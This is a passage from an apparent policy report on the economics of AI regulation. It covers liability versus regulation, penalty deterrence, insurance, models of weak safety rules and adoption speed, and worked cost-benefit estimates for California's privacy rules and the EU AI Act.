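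A prescriptive safe harbour is another way to combine rules. The law sets the goal, and officials publish one detailed method that counts as meeting it. A company may use another method if it can show that the method works as well. This gives small firms certainty without preventing inventive firms from using their own methods. The FDA did something close to this for seafood. Its rule required each processor to write a plan, and its non-binding guidance described limits that would probably satisfy the agency. A processor that preferred other limits had to show scientifically that they were adequate. Harmonised standards play a similar role under the EU's AI Act.

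The optional method can become compulsory in practice, because few firms want to argue with an inspector. If the method is wrong, they all make the same mistake, as builders in New Zealand did with untreated timber. Thousands of homes there were rotting by the time the country rewrote its official designs to require a drained gap behind riskier kinds of cladding.

A regulator that offers a safe harbour for AI therefore needs a way to find out when it has failed. A health ministry could require that software for sorting referral letters miss no more than one urgent letter in 1,000, and accept a pass on a published test as initial proof. Hospitals would then report every patient in the routine pile who turned out to have needed urgent care. If the approved tools handled 50,000 urgent letters a year, the limit would allow about 50 misses. If hospitals reported 100, the ministry would know that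 passing the test no longer meant meeting the limit, and could withdraw the safe harbour until it had a better test.

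## What economic models say about rules, audits and liability

All the regimes described so far are based on the assumption that companies would otherwise spend too little on making their AI systems reliable. Economists explain this underspending by the fact that a company pays the full cost of testing a system, while other people bear much of the harm when it fails. They use models of this problem to work out when lawsuits are enough, when a rule works better, how large a fine needs to be, and how quickly to adopt a technology whose dangers are still unclear. The conclusions depend heavily on the models' assumptions, and two reasonable models lead to opposite recommendations on some questions.

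### When other people bear the harm

Suppose a fault in a vendor's hiring tool would wrongly reject 10,000 applicants and cost each of them $2,000, for a total harm of $20 million. Testing makes the fault less likely, but each extra million spent on it helps less than the one before. Amounts in this table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on testing | Chance of the fault | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Vendor's cost if it pays half the harm | Vendor's cost if it pays a tenth |
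|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Society does best if the vendor spends $2 million. A vendor that expects to pay for half the harm will spend only $1 million, and one that expects to pay for a tenth will spend nothing.

Liability is meant to close this gap. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares its two basic forms. Under strict liability, the vendor pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs then match society's, so it spends $2 million. Under a negligence rule, the vendor pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $2 million of testing, the vendor will spend exactly that, because spending $1 million would bring its total expected cost to $5 million.

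The court has more to do under the negligence rule, because it must work out how much testing was worthwhile. The rule also doesn't limit sales. A vendor that has done the required testing pays nothing for harm from the remaining 12% risk, so it may sell a tool whose expected harm is greater than the profit it brings in.

Customers who know how risky a product is will pay less for a risky one, which can sometimes push sellers to make safer products, as the threat of being sued does. But Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that consumers can't easily tell in advance how often an AI product will produce made-up information, and that some sellers exaggerate what their products can do. In hiring, the customer is the employer, and a rejected applicant has no say in which tool the employer buys.

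### Choosing between lawsuits and regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Applying them leads to somewhat different conclusions for a faulty hiring tool than for a catastrophe, such as an attack with a virus that an AI model helped design.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which is an advantage if the company understands its product better than officials do. Vendors of hiring systems usually do, as do developers of the most capable models. This favours liability in both cases, but less strongly for catastrophes, because even the developer can only guess how likely one is.

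The second is whether the company could pay. If the hiring vendor is a start-up with $2 million in assets, it can pay at most a tenth of the $20 million harm, so on the figures in the table it would do no testing. A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay only 5% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. Regulation avoids this weakness because an inspector can require precautions even from a company that couldn't pay the damages.

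The third is the chance that nobody sues, which favours regulation in both cases. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and few people would spend $50,000 on a lawsuit to recover $2,000. Applicants could sue as a group, but they would first have to discover the fault. Everyone would notice an engineered epidemic, but the victims would have to trace it to a particular model and show that the model made a difference.

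The last factor is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs, whereas regulators must inspect safe and unsafe companies alike. That favours liability for hiring tools, which thousands of employers use. But Shavell's later article cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so regulators could inspect all of them fairly cheaply.

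The case for regulating catastrophic risks in advance is strong. For hiring tools, the case is more evenly balanced and depends mostly on whether applicants can find out how they were assessed. A law that required employers to tell applicants about the software and keep records of its scores would make lawsuits more useful without setting any standard for the tool itself.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator that can't tell which vendors are riskiest might require a modest amount of testing from all of them. The threat of lawsuits would then give the vendors with the most to lose a reason to do more. Compliance with the minimum therefore shouldn't automatically protect a vendor in court. The first version of California's SB 813 would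 have given that protection to developers of certified systems.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares laws that settle the details in advance with laws that leave them to be settled case by case, such as a duty to take reasonable care. (Kaplow calls the second kind "standards", but they are unrelated to technical standards.) A precise rule usually costs more to write, but a vague duty costs more to use because every company needs advice on what it means and every court has to interpret it again.

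A precise rule is therefore cheaper overall than a vague duty when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a vague duty costs $1 million to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $9,000 per use, so it breaks even after 1,000 uses. If 5,000 employers each apply it once, the rule costs $15 million in total and the vague duty $51 million. If only 20 developers each apply it once, the rule costs about $10 million and the vague duty $1.2 million.

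This reasoning supports New York's decision to specify how auditors must calculate the impact ratio, though not necessarily its choice of that statistic. It also supports less specific requirements in laws on the largest developers. It suggests that the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is expensive, because many firms have to interpret it. The harmonised standards are supposed to reduce that cost. But a precise rule has to save enough to cover the cost of writing it before it goes out of date. If changes in AI force officials to rewrite the rule every two years, it has to be used 1,000 times in each two-year period to recover that cost.

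Companies are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it means before they act. A small vendor can look up a formula but may just guess what a court would consider reasonable.

### When breaking the rule pays

However well someone writes a rule, a company that cares only about money will follow it only if breaking it costs more. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *S* the saving from breaking the rule, the company complies when

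q × F > S.

Take a developer that could save $5 million by skipping safety tests it has promised to run. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught and would face a $3 million fine, the expected penalty is

10% × $3 million = $0.3 million.

A company that saves $5 million by breaking a rule, with a 10% chance of being fined $3 million, expects to pay $300,000. It saves more than 16 times that amount. Better detection alone wouldn't deter it, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would pay $3 million to save $5 million. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $50 million at a 10% chance of detection, or $10 million at a 50% chance.

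Illinois's $3 million maximum penalty for a repeat violation is therefore far too small to work alone. For a developer with $10 billion in sales, an EU-style fine of 3% of turnover would raise the expected penalty to $30 million, which is easily enough. The FRONTIER Act's proposed fines of up to $1 million a day would produce an expected penalty of up to $10 million for a 100-day breach.

Fines aren't the only cost of getting caught. Suppose the developer would also lose $30 million in profit as customers left, and would face a 50% chance of lawsuits costing $20 million. Getting caught would then cost it an average of

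$3 million + $30 million + $10 million = $43 million.

At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost is $4.3 million, slightly too little to make the developer run the tests. At 12%, it is about $5.2 million, and the developer runs them. An audit that makes detection slightly more likely can therefore matter a great deal when customers and courts are ready to react, even if the fine is trivial.

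But a company with more to lose also has more reason to hide what it did. If the developer's lawyers halved the chance of detection to 5%, the expected cost would fall to about $2.2 million. Some New York employers seem to have withheld bias audits for this reason. Back-checks like those in Gujarat make hiding harder. None of this affects a developer that commits to almost nothing in its framework.

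Forcing compliance isn't always the right aim either. Shavell's formula bases damages on the harm a company causes, not on what it saves by failing to comply. If a company pays for only one in ten of the harms it causes, each payment should be ten times the harm. Suppose safety tests cost $5 million and skipping them causes $8 million of harm. The penalty should then be $80 million, and the developer will run the tests to avoid an expected penalty of $8 million. If skipping them causes only $2 million of harm, the penalty should be $20 million. The developer will then skip the tests and risk an expected penalty of $2 million, and society is better off because the tests cost more than the harm they would prevent. The formula requires an estimate of the harm, which is reasonable to expect for lost wages but very hard to make for catastrophic risks.

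Raising a penalty above what a company can pay also does little to deter it. A start-up with $4 million in assets will treat an $80 million penalty as a $4 million one.

### Insurers as private regulators

One solution is to require companies to buy insurance, so that an insurer with enough money bears the loss. The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.

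The outcome depends on whether the insurer can observe the vendor's testing. If it could in the earlier hiring example, it would charge a fair premium of $8 million if the vendor did no testing, $4 million if it spent $1 million and $2.4 million if it spent $2 million. The vendor's total costs would again match society's, so it would spend $2 million. If the insurer couldn't observe the testing, it would have to charge the same premium however much the vendor spent, and a fully insured vendor would have no financial reason to test. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss.

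Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can reduce harm by making companies pay part of each claim, inspecting them, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover risky practices, and paying for safety research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged superficial compliance, and helped companies hide information that might increase their liability.

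Trout's test has two stages. First, there must be a problem that insurance could correct, such as a company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, a race to release products, or overconfident founders. Second, insurers must actually correct it, which depends on the kind of customer, risk, insurer and market. Insurance has the most potential to help with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, because market pressure and the company's own judgement do little to prevent them. Dissatisfied customers already give companies some reason to prevent smaller product faults.

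Trout sees considerable potential for insurance among developers of the most capable models but doubts that insurers will realise it unprompted. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer, perhaps a mutual owned by its members, would cover a few major developers. This would prevent insurers from competing to offer the cheapest cover with the fewest questions. The law would bar a developer from using a "pure captive", an insurance company that it owns, because the developer would still bear the whole loss. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so may have an interest in the conclusion, though the company did not fund the research.

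The plan addresses several of the problems with letting companies choose their own auditors, because an insurer loses its own money if it is too lenient. But the insurer would have to set a price with almost no data. If five developers went ten years without a catastrophe, that would provide 50 company-years of data, and by the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as about 6% a year for each company. The fair premium for $10 billion of cover could then be anything from almost nothing to about $600 million a year. An insurer might set the premium by examining developers' safeguards, as an auditor would, but it would find them just as hard to judge.

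Insurance policies also limit how much they pay. If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer bears only the first 1% of the loss. It would still have a financial reason to prevent the disaster, but a weaker one than the public has.

### Can a weak safety rule make AI less safe?

Many AI products involve at least two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and an application firm adapts it for a particular use, such as screening CVs. Legislators have to decide which of them to regulate, and two recent economic models differ on what happens if they regulate only the application firm.

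*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum safety level can reduce safety. In its simplest example, safety is a number, and the finished product earns revenue equal to that number. The developer adds some safety first, and the application firm then adds more. Each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The companies agree how to share the revenue before either invests. The effect is easiest to see when they split it equally.

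With no rule, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now the government requires the application firm to bring safety to at least 0.49. The product was already slightly safer than that, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the application firm to provide all the safety. The application firm earns 0.245 and pays about 0.240, so it makes a very small profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.245 and pays nothing, so its profit rises, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

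Safety can fall further. With the same costs and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces it, and one just above 0.375 would reduce it by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its own effort. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer, though the application firm still does most of the safety work.

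Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the application firm must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They wouldn't do this without a rule, because each gains from the other's work but would rather do less itself. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

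Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In this model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety training to add before competing for customers. A safety minimum below the level the firms would reach anyway has no effect, and a higher one increases total spending on safety.

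Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simple cost formula and its limited treatment of competition and bargaining. Bargaining seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies have already agreed on their shares, so a developer that leaves all the safety work to the application firm still gets half the revenue. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. An application firm that has to do more of the safety work itself gains less from using the AI model and will pay less for it.

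In the first example, the rule no longer backfires if only the payment changes. Suppose the two companies negotiate a flat fee after the developer has invested, and the fee splits the remaining gains equally. With no rule, the developer adds 0.25 and the application firm adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If the government set a minimum of 0.74 and the developer responded by adding nothing, the developer's profit would fall from about 0.19 to 0.10. The developer therefore has no reason to cut back, even though the costs are the same as before and the application firm still has no competitors.

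Which paper's prediction applies depends on how AI companies pay each other. Tsoy's assumptions fit better when a developer sets a new price for each new model, while those of Laufer and colleagues fit better when it changes a model under an existing contract at an agreed price. Neither paper tests its prediction on real contracts. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result is no reason for confidence about the rules in Illinois.

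Neither model supports regulating only application firms when a regulator could also cover the developer. Even in Tsoy's model, the developer may spend too little on safety, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to all the firms. Very strict rules can also make the product unprofitable and drive the developer out of the market. The EU already covers both levels to some extent, with separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses.

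In Tsoy's model, if a law moves part of the application firms' existing liability to the developer, safety doesn't change, because the developer raises its fees to match. In practice, safety might change if the application firms are too small to pay damages and the developer isn't, because the liability would then fall on a company that could pay.

### How fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms

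Regulators also have to decide how quickly to allow a new use of AI while they are still learning about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) recommend starting slowly and speeding up later. In their model, a new technology raises growth across the economy but may turn out to be very harmful, and some industries that adopt it won't be able to stop using it. People learn about the danger over time, however many industries use the technology, and each year without bad news makes a disaster seem less likely.

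Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 30% chance of revealing itself each year. After one quiet year, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%,

and after five quiet years it falls to about 4%.

An industry should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose the gain is $1 billion a year, and an industry using the technology when the danger appears has a 50% chance of being unable to go back. If being stuck would cost $50 billion, the expected loss at the start is

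20% × 30% × 50% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

so the industry should wait. After two quiet years the expected loss falls to about $0.8 billion, and the industry should adopt. An industry that could lose $200 billion should wait six years. Adoption therefore spreads from the safer industries to the more dangerous ones.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that promises faster growth should often spread more slowly. In their model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay is a small loss compared with a long and prosperous future. Companies tend to adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. Where that isn't possible, the government may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

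Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms appear only when people use a technology, so nobody learns about them by waiting. Under this assumption, Gans often reaches the opposite conclusion. Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the alternative assumption that researchers could discover dangers without releasing the product.

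A two-year example shows how much this matters. A technology brings benefits worth $1 billion a year but has a 40% chance of also doing $3 billion of damage a year. A full year of use or laboratory testing reveals whether it does this damage. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice, with second-year amounts discounted by 10%.

| How people learn about the harm | Can users go back? | Adopt fully now | Wait a year |
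|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | +$0.34 billion | 0 |
| Only through use | No | −$0.38 billion | 0 |
| Through laboratory tests | Yes | +$0.34 billion | +$0.54 billion |
| Through laboratory tests | No | −$0.38 billion | +$0.54 billion |

Adopting now has an expected cost of $0.2 billion in the first year. But if harm appears only through use and users can reverse the adoption, the information is worth that cost, because there is a 60% chance they will learn that the technology is safe and keep it. If tests could provide the same information, it would be better to wait for them.

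In Gans's model, partial adoption can also be best when users can't reverse their adoption. If the chance of harm were 30%, for instance, it would be best to start with about 59% of users, which would reveal a good deal while limiting the damage.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their advice suggests, because each suits a different kind of AI. An employer can stop using a bad hiring tool, and many of its faults will appear only with real applicants, so Gans's argument for trying it has some merit. But nobody can recall a powerful model once its weights are public, and waiting for an engineered epidemic is too dangerous a way to learn about the risk. Laboratory tests and a slower release make more sense for those risks, but only if the tests can detect the danger.

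In both models, a lack of bad news is also reassuring. That is reasonable only if someone would notice the harm. In New York, for instance, the small number of complaints about hiring tools didn't mean that violations were rare. A regulator that allows early use to learn from it has to require the measurements that would reveal a problem.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a tax on harm doesn't make such decisions unnecessary. The tax would lead companies to weigh the risks themselves, but developers disagree about how risky their products are, and the regulator can't see what they believe. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm and would earn its developer $5 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the product shouldn't go on sale. But if the tax equals the harm, a developer who puts the chance at 1% expects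 to pay only $1 million and will release it. To stop that developer, the tax due if the harm occurs would have to exceed $500 million. A developer who correctly put the chance at 10%, with an equally risky product worth $20 million, would then expect to pay over $50 million and would abandon it, even though it is worth more than the harm it is expected to do.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must start with a limited trial in a sandbox. The regulator would then use the trial results to approve or withdraw the system. Utah's prescribing pilots roughly follow this pattern, which suits products whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse.

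## Counting costs and benefits: California's privacy rules and the EU AI Act

Economic models can use invented numbers, but a government needs real ones to decide whether a particular rule is worth having. California's privacy agency had to publish a cost-benefit analysis of rules that cover automated decisions, and the European Commission published cost estimates for the AI Act. In both cases a few assumptions determined most of the total, and changing them moved the total by billions.

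### California's first estimate

California requires a detailed economic assessment of any regulation with an expected impact above $50 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, had to produce one for a package of rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The package requires some businesses to assess the privacy risks of using personal data and have an annual cybersecurity audit. Businesses that let software make important decisions about people must also inform those people, explain the decisions on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet compare the estimates with what businesses spend.

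A preliminary estimate in July 2024 put the first-year cost of California's privacy rules at $4.2 billion, according to a law firm's alert, Wilson Sonsini's *Substantial New CCPA Regulations Inch Closer to Reality* (2024). In the full assessment a month later, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 52,326 businesses would pay about $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. Cybersecurity audits accounted for about $2 billion of the first-year cost and automated decisions for $835 million.

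The $835 million shows how rough such figures can be. The economists didn't know how many businesses used the technology, so they considered three possibilities: a quarter of the 52,326, half of them, or all of them. The average is 30,524. They assumed that a software developer in each business would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour. The midpoint is $27,342 per business, and

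30,524 × $27,342 ≈ $835 million.

They based the hours on their own judgement, guided by what industry experts had told them about the other rules.

### What the agency narrowed

Business groups, legislators and Governor Newsom objected that the rules would be costly and might stifle innovation, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. In May 2025 the agency's board agreed to a much narrower draft. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, calling the part on automated decisions "cut to the bone".

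The earlier draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the final rules cover only software that replaces the person or nearly does. The rules on automated decisions no longer apply, for example, when a bank's software scores a loan application and a loan officer reviews the score, understands it and has authority to overrule it. The agency also dropped insurance and criminal justice from the list of important decisions, and removed separate duties for behavioural advertising and for training AI systems.

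According to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), members of the public warned that employers could now exempt themselves from the rules by self-certifying. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness, because the employer decides how much weight to give its software.

One change directly affects reliability. Under the earlier draft, a business that wanted to use hiring software without offering an opt-out had to evaluate the software and adopt policies and training to make sure it worked as intended and didn't discriminate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the software now only has to work for the business's purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. The agency replaced a management-based rule with an outcome-based one that has no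 threshold and no required test. The new rule is cheaper for the business, but it may leave nobody with evidence that the software works.

### Where the savings came from

Agency staff put the first-year cost of the narrower rules at about $1.2 billion, 64% less than before, according to Wilson Sonsini. The estimate for the rules on automated decisions fell from $834 million to $143 million, LAist reported. The agency now expected those rules to cover 10% of businesses, or 5,233. Multiplying 5,233 by the old cost of $27,342 per business gives $143 million, so the entire saving appears to come from covering fewer businesses. The agency based the 10% on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the saving of about $690 million is the difference between two estimates that are both informed guesses.

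The audit estimate fell for three reasons, and only one of them clearly makes audits cheaper. The agency removed some reporting requirements, which it thought would cut the hours by 25%. It also decided that every business should already be following a recognised security framework, because existing law requires reasonable security, and cut the hours by a further 30% for businesses it hadn't previously assumed to have one. If an audit of such a business would have taken 1,000 hours, the simpler rules reduce that to 750, and the new assumption reduces the official figure to 525. A business without a framework still has to do the other 225 hours, but the agency no longer counts them as a cost of the rule.

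Finally, the agency spread the audit deadlines over three years, which delays some costs past the first year but doesn't remove them. This probably helps explain why the ten-year total fell by only half, from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, while the first-year cost fell by almost two thirds. Audits make up 71% of the final ten-year total, and automated decisions, which caused most of the political argument, make up 9%, or $448 million.

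### How the agency counted benefits

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) put a money value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime, and attributed all of it to the audits and risk assessments. It said it couldn't find information to reliably quantify other benefits to consumers, including less discrimination. The rules on automated decisions therefore have a cost of $448 million and no quantified benefit. Judging whether they are worthwhile requires calculating how many wrong decisions they would have to prevent. If a wrong decision costs the person affected $2,000 on average, the rules would have to prevent about 22,000 a year to pay for themselves, or roughly four at each covered business. That seems possible for a large lender and less likely for a small firm that hires ten people a year.

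The cybercrime figure was enormous. Behnke and colleagues took the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI for seven kinds of crime, projected them to 2036, multiplied by five because victims report only some crimes, and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. For 2036 the result was

$105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% ≈ $66.3 billion.

Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a review that the California Chamber of Commerce commissioned, found a basic mistake in the projection. Their figures imply that reported losses from corporate data breaches rose 529%, or about 6.3-fold, between 2016 and 2023. The economists behind the projection divided 529% by eight years to get 66% a year, then compounded that rate. But growth of 66% a year over the seven years between those dates would have multiplied losses by 35. The correct rate is 30% a year. Over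 the 13 years to 2036, using the wrong rate makes projected losses from data breaches about 24 times too high.

With this correction, Genest and Williams put the benefit in 2036 at $6.7 billion, about a tenth of the official figure, though the same formula gives $5.8 billion when applied to their corrected losses of $9.2 billion. They also questioned the other two numbers. The multiplier of five came from a study of ransomware, which made up about 1% of the losses. The 12.6% came from an IBM report on how much more breaches cost companies with staff shortages, complicated systems or poor compliance, which isn't the same as the effect of requiring an audit.

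In the final version, the agency raised its estimate of the ten-year benefit from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the rules were weaker and the audits started later. The agency attributed the rise to the cumulative effect of the rules once they were fully in force. But the ten-year period also started a year later, and the benefit in its last year rose by 67%, from $66.3 billion to $111 billion. That is almost exactly one more year of growth at the disputed rate, which suggests that the mistake was still in the calculation. If the rules prevent 12.6% of losses, a benefit of $111 billion implies that without them cybercrime would cost California about $880 billion in 2037.

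### Who else disputed the figures

The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but questioned its results. The assessment described a $6 billion rise in state revenue as a 0.3% increase, which would imply a state budget of about $2 trillion. The department also asked for an explanation of the projection that investment across the whole economy would be almost 36% higher by 2036. A privacy rule is very unlikely to raise investment that much. The projection follows from feeding the inflated cybercrime savings into a model of the state's economy.

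Genest and Williams thought Behnke and colleagues had underestimated the costs. The economists had used wages without benefits such as health insurance, left out companies based in other states, and ignored much of the continuing cost of running a human alternative for people who opt out. Genest and Williams also pointed out an inconsistency: in estimating the cost of risk assessments, the economists assumed that businesses already did most of the work under existing law, but in estimating the benefits, they credited the new rules with a large fall in crime.

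Both sides used the figures selectively. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* cites the agency's prediction of 126,000 lost jobs by 2030 but not its prediction of 241,000 extra jobs by 2036. When the board adopted the rules, CalChamber called the analysis "paper-thin".

The comparison with alternatives, which is supposed to show whether a cheaper rule would be enough, was also of little use by the end of the rulemaking. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists the adopted rules at $4.8 billion and a less strict version at $7.8 billion, though a less strict version shouldn't cost more. The agency probably updated its estimate for the adopted rules and left the alternatives on the old assumptions.

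The audits and risk assessments might still be worth their cost. Even if only a tenth of the $282 billion is real, that $28 billion would be almost six times the cost of the whole package. The rules would cover their cost by preventing just over 2% of cybercrime losses instead of 12.6%, or about 4% if the true cost were twice the official one. It is uncertain whether compulsory audits achieve even that, since Genest and Williams found no study showing that such audits reduce successful attacks. Enforcement may also be limited, since Behnke and colleagues budgeted for half of one analyst's time to handle the documents that businesses submit.

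### What the AI Act costs per system

The EU's estimates raised the same question of what firms would do anyway. In April 2021 the Commission published a supporting study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and two consultancies. The study put compliance at 17% of AI investment costs, according to the legal-news service DataGuidance. For an average high-risk system, which the Commission valued at about €170,000, that would be roughly €29,000. The Commission's proposal gave a much lower estimate, €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Much of the gap seems to depend on how much testing and record-keeping a careful firm would do without the law.

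The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, drew a far more alarming conclusion from the study. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

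CEPS (2021) replied that September, noting that these figures drew on its own study. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that did none of the required work already. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If a tenth of AI spending goes on such systems, a 17% cost on each amounts to 1.7% of all AI spending, which makes a fall of almost 20% in total investment hard to believe. Most of the €400,000 went on building a quality management system from scratch. A firm pays for that once, not for every product, and makers of medical devices will usually have such a system already.

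The reply doesn't prove the official estimate was right. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson discussed Mueller's analysis and also criticised the Commission's. A start-up with one product and no quality management system could face a bill close to Mueller's figure, even if the average firm wouldn't. This is a good argument for the simplified system that the 2026 amendments allow smaller firms to use.

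The €31 billion figure described the draft law, but it was still appearing in March 2026. That month, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, called for lighter rules for makers of machines and medical devices. Legislators had rewritten much of the Act since 2021, so an estimate from that year would be poor evidence of what it costs now.

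The amendments to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 included more real-world testing and central oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models. The Commission said that its wider package of digital reforms, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity reporting, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The AI amendments account for only part of that saving. The figure also leaves out any protection that people lose, and counting only savings would make repealing the whole Act look even better. Because the main duties now start in December 2027, nobody will have good data on actual costs before 2028.

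### When would a frontier audit pay for itself?

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate a benefit that nobody can measure. It calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and leaves people to judge whether that is plausible. Suppose a yearly audit of a frontier developer costs $10 million, which is well above most current estimates. If it is meant to prevent an incident that would do $1 billion of damage, it pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of that incident by

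$10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1 percentage point.

An audit that cut the chance from 3% a year to 2% would break even. If the chance started at 0.5%, even a perfect audit would cost more than it saved.

Including deaths changes the result of the cost-benefit comparison. US agencies put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, based mainly on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses about that figure.

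| Harm if the incident happens | Value | Reduction in the yearly chance needed to justify $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of damage | $1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 50 deaths | $650 million | 1 in 65 |
| $1 billion of damage and 50 deaths | $1.65 billion | 1 in 165 |
| 1,000 deaths | $13 billion | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | 1 in 1.3 million |

To justify its cost, the audit has to achieve quite a lot if the incident barely meets Illinois's definition of a catastrophe, but almost nothing, at least on paper, if the incident is an engineered epidemic.

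An audit's value depends on the starting probability of disaster, which nobody knows. Suppose an audit removes a tenth of the risk of an epidemic that would kill a million people. The audit is worth $1.3 billion if the risk is one in 1,000 a year, but only $130,000 if it is one in 10 million, in which case the developer should spend the money on something else. Existing tests can't tell these two cases apart. But because the possible loss is so large, someone who gives the higher risk only a 1% chance of being right, and the lower one 99%, should still value the audit at about $13 million, slightly more than it costs.

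Supporters of a useless audit could justify it with the same arithmetic by merely asserting that it removed a tenth of the risk. Factories in Gujarat paid for audits for years while most of them exceeded the smoke limit. Anyone making the calculation therefore needs to specify what the audit would catch, such as stolen model weights or skipped biological tests, and who would then act on it. Illinois's auditors don't have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so any particular figure for the risk their audits remove is hard to defend.

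### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, is probably the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis. He argues that without it, officials respond to vivid fears and organised lobbies, and that estimating consequences forces them to set priorities. Tammy Tengs and John Graham supported this argument in 1996 by comparing 185 American life-saving measures and calculating that moving the same money to the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

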